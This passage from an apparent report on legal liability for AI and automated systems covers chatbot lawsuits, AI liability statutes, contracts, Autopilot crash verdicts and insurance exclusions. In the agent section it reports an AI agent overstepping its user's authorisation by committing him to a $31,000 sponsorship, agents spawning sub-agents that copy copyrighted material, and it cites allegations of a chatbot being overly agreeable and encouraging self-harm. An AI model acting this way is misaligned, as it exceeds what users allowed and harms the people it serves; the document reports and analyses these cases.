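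Companies often argue that software is a service, which would put it outside product liability. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida ruled that Garcia could treat the app as a product where her claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) compares the ruling with lawsuits against social media companies, where plaintiffs challenged design choices such as endless scrolling and the lack of age checks.

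In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle this and several related cases. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings, and the companies did not disclose what they would pay. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or ask to reopen the case. No jury decided whether the chatbot's design caused Setzer's death. Other judges are free to disagree with the ruling that the app could be a product, because no appeals court reviewed it.

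Nobody could read every message on a popular chatbot before its user does, so if Garcia's theory spreads, it will raise the cost of offering such a chatbot at all. Companies can respond by checking users' ages or changing how the chatbot behaves, and might involve a person only when a conversation turns to suicide.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own states' courts. The suits allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable, that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice, and that the company misled consumers about the chatbot's safety (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). The states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Some also ask the courts to restrict self-improving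 models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. OpenAI points to its parental controls and other protections for young users.

The suits are at an early stage. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, observe that the states share counsel and that long passages of the complaints are identical. So although OpenAI faces suits in eight courts, they are not independent assessments of the evidence.

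Consumer protection law can be easier to use than Garcia's approach, because a state can often win penalties for misleading statements without proving that a particular answer injured a particular person. Florida sued OpenAI in June and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). If a court counted 100,000 misled users as separate violations, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion. Adding a human reviewer would not make a misleading safety claim true, so these suits raise the cost of selling AI to the public more than the cost of letting AI make decisions without a person.

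Florida also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. If that claim succeeds, the individual who pays will be the chief executive rather than a junior employee who approved an output.

### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. These defendants cannot offer the system's autonomy as a standalone defence (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). A narrower rule in Connecticut's SB 5 has, since 1 October, barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

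AB 316 stops a company from reducing its liability by removing a person from a decision, but it does not increase that liability or change the rest of a claim. The injured person must still prove negligence or a defect, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault, such as an employee who approved the decision.

### Europe's new rules, and the ones it dropped

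The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. Manufacturers are strictly liable for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for some damage to property and data. They remain responsible for defects introduced by updates under their control. A company that substantially modifies a system can become liable as its manufacturer.

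The directive makes these claims easier to prove. If the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the defendant refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the injury. The defendant can rebut each presumption.

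These rules make human reviewers less useful for protecting manufacturers from liability. If a diagnostic system misses a tumour because of a defect and a careless doctor approves the result, the doctor's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, although the manufacturer may seek a contribution from the hospital. But the directive does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so it gives no new reason to hire a reviewer to an airline that wrongly refuses refunds or an employer whose software screens out older applicants.

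The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have reached more of those companies. It covered fault-based claims, including those against businesses that use AI. If a company had failed to monitor a high-risk system, or to suspend it when the instructions required, a court could have presumed that this failure led to the harmful output. A similar presumption would have applied to developers whose high-risk systems did not allow effective human oversight. Of the measures discussed here, this one would have tied liability most directly to a lack of human oversight. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Each country's own law still governs claims against deployers for carelessness.

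### Two opposite bills in Congress

In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would widen developers' liability. It would classify AI systems as products, let individuals and governments sue developers in federal court over defective designs or inadequate warnings, and restrict developers' use of contracts to escape that liability. The bill would raise the cost of developing AI whether or not a person reviews the results.

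The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits over errors in AI tools used by doctors, lawyers and other professionals, provided the developers published information about how their systems work and where they fail. The professionals would remain responsible for checking the output. A patient harmed by a wrong AI diagnosis might then be able to sue only the doctor and her employer.

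Professionals already bear some of this risk. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief containing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and defended it after their opponents questioned whether the decisions existed. The judge found that they had abandoned their role as gatekeepers and imposed a $5,000 penalty. The lawyers could easily have looked up the cases, whereas a doctor may have no comparable way to check an AI's reading of a scan. Under the RISE Act, she could still bear more of the liability if that reading is wrong.

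Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027. A third proposal, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, would require consumer agents to act within an authorisation that the user can revoke and to keep records of what they do, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. The Act would not settle who pays, but those records could help a court work out who caused a loss.

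### How contracts move the bill

A contract may change who finally pays, whatever a court decides. Vendors commonly use three kinds of clause. Under a disclaimer, the vendor does not promise accurate results. A cap limits what the customer can recover, often to the previous year's fees, as in the OpenAI terms described earlier. An indemnity requires one party to cover claims made against the other.

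Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 a year for software that decides which emergency patients to admit. The software wrongly sends a patient home, a nurse approves the decision, and the patient sues and wins $5 million. The jury assigns 60 percent of the fault to the developer and 40 percent to the hospital. Some states allow the patient to collect the whole sum from the hospital, so the patient does, and the hospital then seeks reimbursement from the developer.

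| Contract | Hospital finally pays | Developer finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| No clause about liability | $2 million | $3 million |
| Developer's liability capped at one year's fees | $4.8 million | $200,000 |
| Hospital must indemnify the developer | $5 million | $0 |
| Hospital negotiates a $2 million cap | $3 million | $2 million |

The patient never signed the contract, so the cap does not stop her from suing the developer directly. If she did, the developer might have to pay her the full $5 million. It could then recover only the hospital's $2 million share, unless the hospital had agreed to indemnify it, in which case it could recover the full amount. An indemnity is worth little if the hospital cannot pay. Courts may also refuse to enforce some clauses, and the European directive bars manufacturers from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person.

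These clauses leave the hospital with nearly all the cost of the software's mistakes, which gives it a stronger reason to check the software's decisions. They also weaken the developer's reason to prevent those mistakes, even though the developer could fix a fault for every hospital at once. Each hospital may instead pay its own nurses to look for the same error.

Contracts can also require review by a named person or someone in a particular job. If the terms require the customer to have a qualified person check each result, a hospital that lets the software act alone may lose any protection the vendor offered. A nurse's approval then preserves the hospital's claim against the vendor, even if she catches no errors. Fellows advises employers to keep human review meaningful and to examine what their vendors promise about bias testing, indemnities and the right to audit.

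### Whether tort law can cope with agents

Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

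Yao uses this incident, which the *New York Times* reported in March 2026, to argue that agents strain tort law, which covers negligence and product liability. In negligence, defendants generally pay only for harm they could have foreseen. Heyneman could not have known what steps the agent would take, and its developer could not have predicted this particular deal. Neither is liable if courts require that much foresight, but if courts pretend the deal was foreseeable, the requirement no longer limits anyone's liability.

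In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe a similar gap. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, the user gave only a general instruction, and the developer can say that it supplied a general-purpose tool, so the agents' autonomy protects everyone involved from liability. Mukherjee and Chang warn that when courts or prosecutors do want someone to blame, they may choose the nearest person, however little control that person had.

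Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks this kind of argument exaggerates how unusual AI is, an assumption he calls "technological exceptionalism". In his view, most AI resembles traditional products, and the law needs adjusting only for some systems, mainly those that are very complex or that create large benefits for people other than their owners. In the second case, a company that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may use too little of a valuable technology.

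Herbosch points to medical malpractice law, where courts have found ways to handle cases in which causation is hard to prove. A patient who was already ill often cannot prove that better treatment would have saved her, so some US states compensate her for the lost chance. If a careless delay cut her chance of recovery from 40 to 25 percent, and the full loss was worth $100,000, she might receive $15,000. Courts could treat an applicant wrongly screened out of a job in the same way, though they would need to know roughly what chance the applicant had.

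Herbosch also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, like a faulty part in a car. This would help claimants considerably under US law, because they can win a manufacturing-defect claim without showing that the maker was careless, whereas a design-defect claim often depends on whether a safer alternative was reasonable. Developers could object that a faulty part departs from the intended design, while the training data may be exactly what they meant to use.

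Anat Lior, the strict-liability advocate, replies that a developer need not predict a particular failure if it can foresee that agents will sometimes act against their users' wishes. Courts reason this way about people too, since an employer cannot predict which mistake a new driver will make. Yao accepts that this establishes a duty of care, but says it does not show how to divide the loss between Heyneman and the developer.

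Yao's solution relies heavily on existing law. A court would read the interaction log to find where the agent left the task its user had authorised. If the user and agent were working to a shared plan, the court would borrow from the rules on contractors and professional advice. If the agent had acted on its own, the court would look to product liability and the rules for employees who abandon their work to pursue their own projects. Although Yao and Herbosch disagree over foreseeability, both expect courts to adapt old rules. Yao thinks courts first need a better way to reconstruct what happened.

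Agency law may also leave a gap in the duties developers owe users. In a forthcoming article described by The Regulatory Review, Christina Lee calls developers "shadow principals" because they can influence an agent without its user knowing. For example, a developer might configure a shopping agent to favour stores that share revenue with the developer. Lee argues that courts have no clear basis for holding developers to some of the duties that would otherwise protect users.

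The cases so far give Herbosch some support. The tribunal readily linked Air Canada's chatbot to Moffatt's purchase, and Lin read the ordinary meaning of "agent" as broad enough to include Workday. But in both cases a company was using software for a task it had chosen, so neither addressed the long chains of unplanned action that worry Yao. Garcia's case, in which a chatbot allegedly came to encourage self-harm over many conversations, might have addressed them, but it settled.

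Mobley's case also shows how hard such claims can be to prove. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people who joined the age claim, and that the plaintiffs' own expert declined to give an opinion on causation. It also says applicants reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The court has also ruled that legal privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data. These problems have more to do with records and access to evidence than with autonomy, and a badly documented human hiring process could create them too. They still reduce what an employer or vendor can expect to pay for its errors, which makes a reviewer who prevents those errors less valuable.

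Yao wants courts to ask whether a developer built a "Reasonable Agent", which checks its limits, discloses uncertainty, confirms important steps with the user and keeps a log. Under that standard, Heyneman's agent should have waited for his approval before committing him to a $31,000 sponsorship, but could have sent the first emails without it. The standard would give the developer a financial reason to put a person back into the few steps where a mistake is expensive.

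Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, also want human review at clear thresholds, with a higher standard for decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and healthcare. They would count substantive review as oversight, but not a nominal right to intervene. The Moffatt decision and the Mobley rulings so far did not depend on that distinction, and AB 316 does not make it.

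## Crash lawsuits that divide blame between driver and manufacturer

Lawsuits over automated car crashes offer better evidence about human oversight than most other lawsuits, because the vehicle records what the driver and the software were each doing before the impact. Who can be blamed depends largely on whether the car was using driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a person supervises and remains responsible, or was in driverless operation, where nobody has to watch the road. A company that sells driver assistance can argue that the driver should have prevented the crash, a defense unavailable to a driverless taxi company.

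### A test driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US transport accidents, published its findings in 2019. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It calculated that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before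 emergency action to avoid braking for false alarms. It had also disabled Volvo's own automatic braking while the test software drove, and relied on Vasquez to brake.

Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its test drivers weakly and doing too little about the complacency that develops when people watch a system that usually works. Five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one.

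Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a county prosecutor said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no civil jury divided fault between the company and its employee.

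People often cite Vasquez as an example of a moral crumple zone, but the description fits imperfectly because she could have stopped the car if she had been watching. Still, Uber relied on one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, and it switched off a system that might have helped when her attention lapsed. Uber still reached a civil settlement, but her presence in the car meant prosecutors could charge her instead of the company.

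### The crash in Key Largo

A civil jury divided the blame between the driver and Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the first federal jury verdict over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes the crash.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 miles an hour, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. The car displayed an alert that cruise control would not brake, while Autopilot continued to steer. McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car's sensors detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car sounded no warning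 and did not brake. Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before the crash, giving only a visual alert.

The Tesla pushed the Tahoe into two people standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. "I dropped my phone, and looked down," McGee told police, according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). He later acknowledged that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about eleven seconds' travel at that speed. Angulo and the Benavides family settled with McGee and continued their case against Tesla.

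The plaintiffs argued that Tesla encouraged drivers to stop paying attention and did too little when they stopped. Their evidence included a Tesla video stating that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". Tesla had staged parts of the video, and one of its cars crashed during filming. Two days before the Key Largo crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe, and compared drivers to the people who once operated elevators.

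The plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee had seen the video or heard Musk's predictions, so they also had to show what was wrong with the car.

| Alleged fault | Plaintiffs' evidence | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot worked on unsuitable roads | The manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the car did not enforce this | Industry guidance left that choice to the driver |
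| Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive | McGee resumed using it after repeated lockouts | A manufacturer need not prevent every misuse |
| The car detected the obstacle but did not warn or brake | Video reconstructed from the car's data showed what it had detected | No 2019 car would have braked for a parked vehicle outside its lane, especially with the driver accelerating |
| Tesla's warnings were inadequate | The name and marketing suggested that the car could drive itself | The screen and manual told drivers to stay attentive |

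If a driver ignored enough warnings, Autopilot became unavailable for the rest of the drive, which the court order calls a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, many less than ten minutes apart. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. On his final trip he had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings, and was one chime away from another strikeout. Tesla's records therefore showed that McGee was not supervising Autopilot, but Tesla did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of it.

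After investigating an earlier Autopilot death, the NTSB recommended in 2017 that manufacturers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers' attention better. Tesla did not respond. The US road safety regulator later concluded that Autopilot combined "weak usage controls" with a high degree of control over the car. This led to a recall in December 2023, but Tesla still did not confine Autopilot to suitable roads.

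It was harder to prove that a different design would have saved Benavides. The plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings accepted that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot. She also had no study showing that the name Autopilot confused drivers. A survey Tesla commissioned in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself. McGee did not think this. He testified that he knew it was his job to watch for stop signs but expected the car to stop before hitting a parked vehicle.

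In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented Autopilot, because neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said. She also dismissed a claim of defective manufacture, but she let the claims of defective design and inadequate warnings go to a jury, reasoning that an injury can have more than one substantial cause. She allowed the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Four months earlier, in *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court had refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. Bloom ruled that her case was different because she had seen evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it, and that other manufacturers had avoided it.

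### How the jury divided the loss

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed its share:

$$0.33 \times 129 = 42.57 \text{ million dollars}$$

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement, according to a Reuters headline listed in Horvitz & Levy's *Tesla Ordered to Pay $243 Million in Fatal Autopilot Lawsuit*.

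Tesla (2025) asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that the driver, McGee, had caused the crash alone by ignoring or overriding every safety feature in the car, and that no vehicle available in 2019 could have prevented it. It also objected that jurors had heard prejudicial evidence about Musk, other crashes and Tesla's handling of the crash data. Even if the verdict stood, Tesla argued, compensation for the victims' losses should be no more than $69 million, which would reduce its share to $23 million.

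An independent researcher recovered crash records that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist, and in October 2025 the trial judge sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla had said in its August motion that the court found no bad faith.

In February 2026 Bloom upheld the verdict, ruling that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

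### The arguments on appeal

Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which a trade association for insurers joined, argues that the jury faulted Tesla for leaving out three technologies that were not standard in 2019: geofencing (software that stops a feature from working outside approved places), camera-based driver monitoring, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

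Florida courts have two tests for a defective design. A design is defective under the first if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It is defective under the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. The Chamber argues that the Model S was not defective under either test, because consumers did not expect these features and some had drawbacks. For example, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for objects that aren't there, and another driver may then hit it from behind.

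This argument is stronger for braking than for geofencing, because the plaintiffs presented evidence that General Motors had already geofenced Super Cruise, its driver-assistance system for Cadillacs. Tesla replies that no comparable 2019 car had all the features the plaintiffs wanted, but the plaintiffs did not need all of those features to show that the car was defective. Tesla has a better chance with its procedural argument to Bloom that it deserves a new trial if any one of the theories the jury considered lacked enough evidence.

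The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-oriented legal group, deals only with punitive damages. It argues that a manufacturer should not pay them if it complied with industry standards, if it took steps to reduce the risk, or if someone else was mainly responsible. If the court accepted the third condition, a manufacturer would owe no punitive damages when the driver was more than half to blame, however badly the manufacturer had behaved.

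The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the judgment, or at least reduce the punitive award. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. According to the Foundation, the plaintiffs would apply that cap to the full $129 million in compensatory damages, allowing up to $387 million. Tesla's supporters would apply it only to Tesla's $42.57 million share, allowing up to $127.71 million. On their reading, McGee's share of the fault lowers both the compensation Tesla owes and the cap on its punitive damages.

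The Foundation also argues that the US Constitution allows punitive damages no greater than Tesla's share of the compensation. The main possible outcomes, before interest, are:

| Eleventh Circuit's decision | Compensation | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uphold the judgment | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Cap punitive damages at three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
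| Limit them to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| Remove them | $42.6 million | $0 | $42.6 million |
| Find Tesla not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the court removes the punitive damages, Tesla will pay less than the $60 million settlement it reportedly rejected, not counting legal costs.

Tesla's supporters also warn that the verdict will deter innovation. They argue that almost any safety feature, including a seat belt, may protect many people while encouraging a few to drive less carefully, and that manufacturers may leave a feature out if they must pay whenever that happens. The plaintiffs answer that Autopilot itself induces reckless driving. According to CBT News, their lawyer Brett Schreiber says the verdict reflects shared responsibility and is "not an indictment of autonomous vehicles as a whole". A seat belt also differs from Autopilot in an important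 way, because it does not take over the task its wearer is supposed to be doing.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the Eleventh Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet.

Florida Senate Bill 1616, filed by Senator Tom Leek, would have limited manufacturers' liability for advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee on 13 March 2026, though legislators can reintroduce it.

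### Tesla's other cases

Most suits over Tesla crashes end without a verdict. One followed the death of Genesis Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a fire engine on a California motorway at about 70 miles an hour in February 2023 with Autopilot engaged. The crash also seriously injured his brother. The judge allowed the family to argue that Tesla fraudulently misrepresented what Autopilot could do. Tesla then settled on confidential terms in September 2026, according to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

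The same report says that Tesla has settled more of its pending cases since Bloom upheld the Benavides verdict, including one in June 2026 over a pedestrian's death. The verdict may have strengthened the claimants' bargaining position, but the settlement terms are confidential, so it is impossible to tell by how much. Electrek puts claimants' total demands against Tesla at up to $14.5 billion, though Tesla may end up paying only a small part of that.

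A driver's actions can still weaken a claim considerably. The NTSB found that a Tesla driver who crashed into a Texas family's home, killing a 76-year-old woman, had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden the driver-assistance system (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). McGee had pressed the accelerator by no more than 20 percent, and both sides accepted that Autopilot remained at least partly engaged.

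### When there is no driver

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and began pulling the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise could blame the other driver for the first impact, but Cruise alone was responsible for the decision to pull over. The pedestrian settled for between $8 million and $12 million, according to press reports. Cruise's dealings with regulators did the company more damage. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits in the same month as the crash, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. Federal regulators later fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, and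 it paid another $500,000 to resolve a criminal case over a false report.

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It had spent more than $10 billion on the company, about a thousand times the reported settlement. Compensation alone would probably not have stopped the business, but losing its permits immediately took its driverless taxis off California's roads.

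Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has continued to expand while facing injury suits. In June 2025 a San Francisco cyclist, Jenifer Hanki, sued it after a passenger opened a taxi door into her path. She alleged that the taxi had stopped illegally and that a system meant to warn passengers about approaching cyclists had failed. A careless passenger or another motorist may share the blame for an injury, but Waymo cannot argue that someone else was supposed to be supervising its driving.

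Lawsuits over driverless taxis can be simpler for the claimant than those over driver-assistance systems. Someone hit by a driverless taxi that ran a red light can argue that the company drove carelessly, as they would against an ordinary taxi firm. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* needed experts to explain how Autopilot's design had affected a driver who admitted that he wasn't looking. Operators may still find the extra liability affordable if their cars crash less often, and Waymo has a considerably better claims record than human drivers.

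### Britain's dividing line

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles in advance much of the question of how to divide blame between driver and manufacturer. The government may authorise a vehicle to drive itself if it can do so safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. A company, normally the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The Act requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles that drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers.

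While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for offences such as careless or dangerous driving. She must still take over when the car gives adequate warning, and she remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The company can be fined or lose its authorisation, and it commits an offence if it gives regulators false or misleading safety information.

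An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, requires the insurer to pay the victim if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. That task may fall to the insurer, which is likely to have more money and expertise.

The 2024 Act also restricts marketing that could make people think an unauthorised car can drive itself. This addresses part of the complaint about Autopilot, but drivers are still responsible for supervising driver-assistance systems. A manufacturer can avoid responsibility for the driving by not applying for authorisation. The government has aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so no court has yet tested how well this division of responsibility works.

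Some manufacturers have accepted responsibility voluntarily. Mercedes-Benz said it would take responsibility for crashes caused by Drive Pilot, which lets drivers look away from the road at limited speeds on certain motorways. In January 2026 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that Mercedes was dropping the option from its updated S-Class because of high costs and weak demand. The company kept developing driver assistance that works on more roads but requires the driver to supervise. The Chinese manufacturer BYD promised in 2025 to cover losses from its automated parking in China, where crashes happen at low speed and usually cost little.

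### What a supervising driver is worth to a manufacturer

Suppose a crash causes $10 million of harm, and a jury assigns 67 percent of the fault to the driver and 33 percent to the manufacturer. Without punitive damages, what the manufacturer owes depends on who was hurt and where the crash happened. For comparison, the last row shows a driverless car that was entirely at fault.

| Injured person and local rule | Manufacturer pays |
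|---|---|
| Bystander, where each defendant pays only its own share | $3.3 million |
| Bystander, where the manufacturer must cover what the driver cannot pay, and the driver has $100,000 | $9.9 million |
| Driver, where being more than half at fault bars a claim | $0 |
| Driver, where fault only reduces the award | $3.3 million |
| Bystander hit by a driverless car | $10 million |

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. If a jury divided fault the same way in one of those cases, the driver's family would collect nothing in most states, which bar recovery when the driver was mostly at fault. Florida adopted this rule in 2023, after the Key Largo crash. California, where the Mendoza family sued, lets a driver who was mostly at fault recover part of the loss. An injured passenger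 need not share the driver's blame.

Under driver-assistance law, manufacturers therefore benefit from keeping a person in the seat who can be held responsible, and they benefit most when that person is also the victim. They benefit even if the person supervises poorly because, within limits, the less attentive the driver is, the smaller the manufacturer's share of the blame. In the Key Largo case, Tesla could cite McGee's inattention in its defence even though its own system had recorded that inattention 23 times.

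The Benavides verdict weakens this reward in two ways. The jury treated the driver's inattention partly as a consequence of the design, so evidence that the driver wasn't watching can now help prove the case against the manufacturer. The punitive damages also exceed what Tesla saved by sharing fault with the driver. Tesla owes 33 percent of the victims' losses in compensation, but punitive damages raise its total to 188 percent. A driverless operator that was entirely at fault and owed no punitive damages would pay 100 percent.

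One such award does not make driver assistance the more expensive choice overall. If a manufacturer's usual share is 33 percent, and some proportion *p* of cases also produce punitive damages on the Benavides scale, its average bill matches the driverless operator's when

$$0.33 + p \times \frac{200}{129} = 1$$

This gives a *p* of about 43 percent, the share of comparable bystander cases in which juries would have to award punitive damages on this scale to eliminate the discount. The calculation leaves out the many cases in which an injured driver recovers nothing. If the Eleventh Circuit limits punitive damages to Tesla's share of the compensation, Tesla will pay 66 percent of the losses, still well below the driverless operator's share.

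The verdict may instead change how manufacturers supervise their drivers. The plaintiffs' expert Alan Moore suggested disabling automatic steering for a week after three forced disengagements, and explaining to drivers why each one happened. Either change would keep a human driver and might make supervision more effective. Both are probably much cheaper than making a car safe enough to drive alone, but drivers may not pay for a system that keeps locking them out.

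Carmakers seem to take the verdict seriously. Fortune (2025) reported that companies developing self-driving features worried that future juries might hold them liable even when drivers acted recklessly. But the effect of the verdict is hard to separate from pressure by regulators. In February 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Tesla had stopped using the name "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state, which spared the company a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell them.

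Liability could also push Tesla toward removing drivers altogether, which Marquette notes is the eventual aim of its expanding robotaxi business. Tesla could then not reduce the damages it owes by shifting part of the blame to a supervising driver, but it would no longer have to persuade a jury that a person it had encouraged to relax should have been paying attention.

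## Insurance policy wordings that exclude or cap AI losses

A carmaker, hospital or airline that has to compensate someone for an AI system's mistake will usually ask its insurers to pay, and whether they do depends on the wording of its policies. Until recently most policies did not mention AI, so insurers covered many AI losses by default. Since 2024 insurers have begun to mention AI in their policies, sometimes to promise cover but more often to remove or cap it. Such terms could favour human reviewers by giving better cover to decisions that a person has approved.

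### From silent coverage to explicit terms

Insurers responded to hacking in a similar way. The first cyber policies appeared in the late 1990s, with narrow cover and low limits. Over the next two decades, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy language for US insurers, wrote exclusions that removed data losses from ordinary liability policies. Specialist insurers sold separate cyber cover during the same period. According to CSIS, breaches at Target, Sony Pictures, Anthem and Equifax between 2013 and 2017 gave insurers the loss records they needed to price cyber cover.

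AI terms have developed much faster. In October 2024, AXA XL launched an endorsement, an addition that changes a policy's terms, to cover some generative AI losses under its cyber policy. It applied only to companies with their own AI models, not to those that only used tools such as ChatGPT. W.R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion in 2025. That July, the Insurance Services Office (ISO) published standard AI exclusions for use from January 2026.

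Companies that lost cyber cover under their ordinary policies could already buy a separate cyber policy. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes (2026) found no equivalent AI policy from "admitted" insurers, the state-licensed companies whose policy forms regulators review. Some specialist insurers do sell AI cover.

### The Verisk forms

ISO belongs to the data company Verisk. Each insurer decides whether to add ISO's three AI exclusions to a customer's policy. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reprints the full text of the exclusions.

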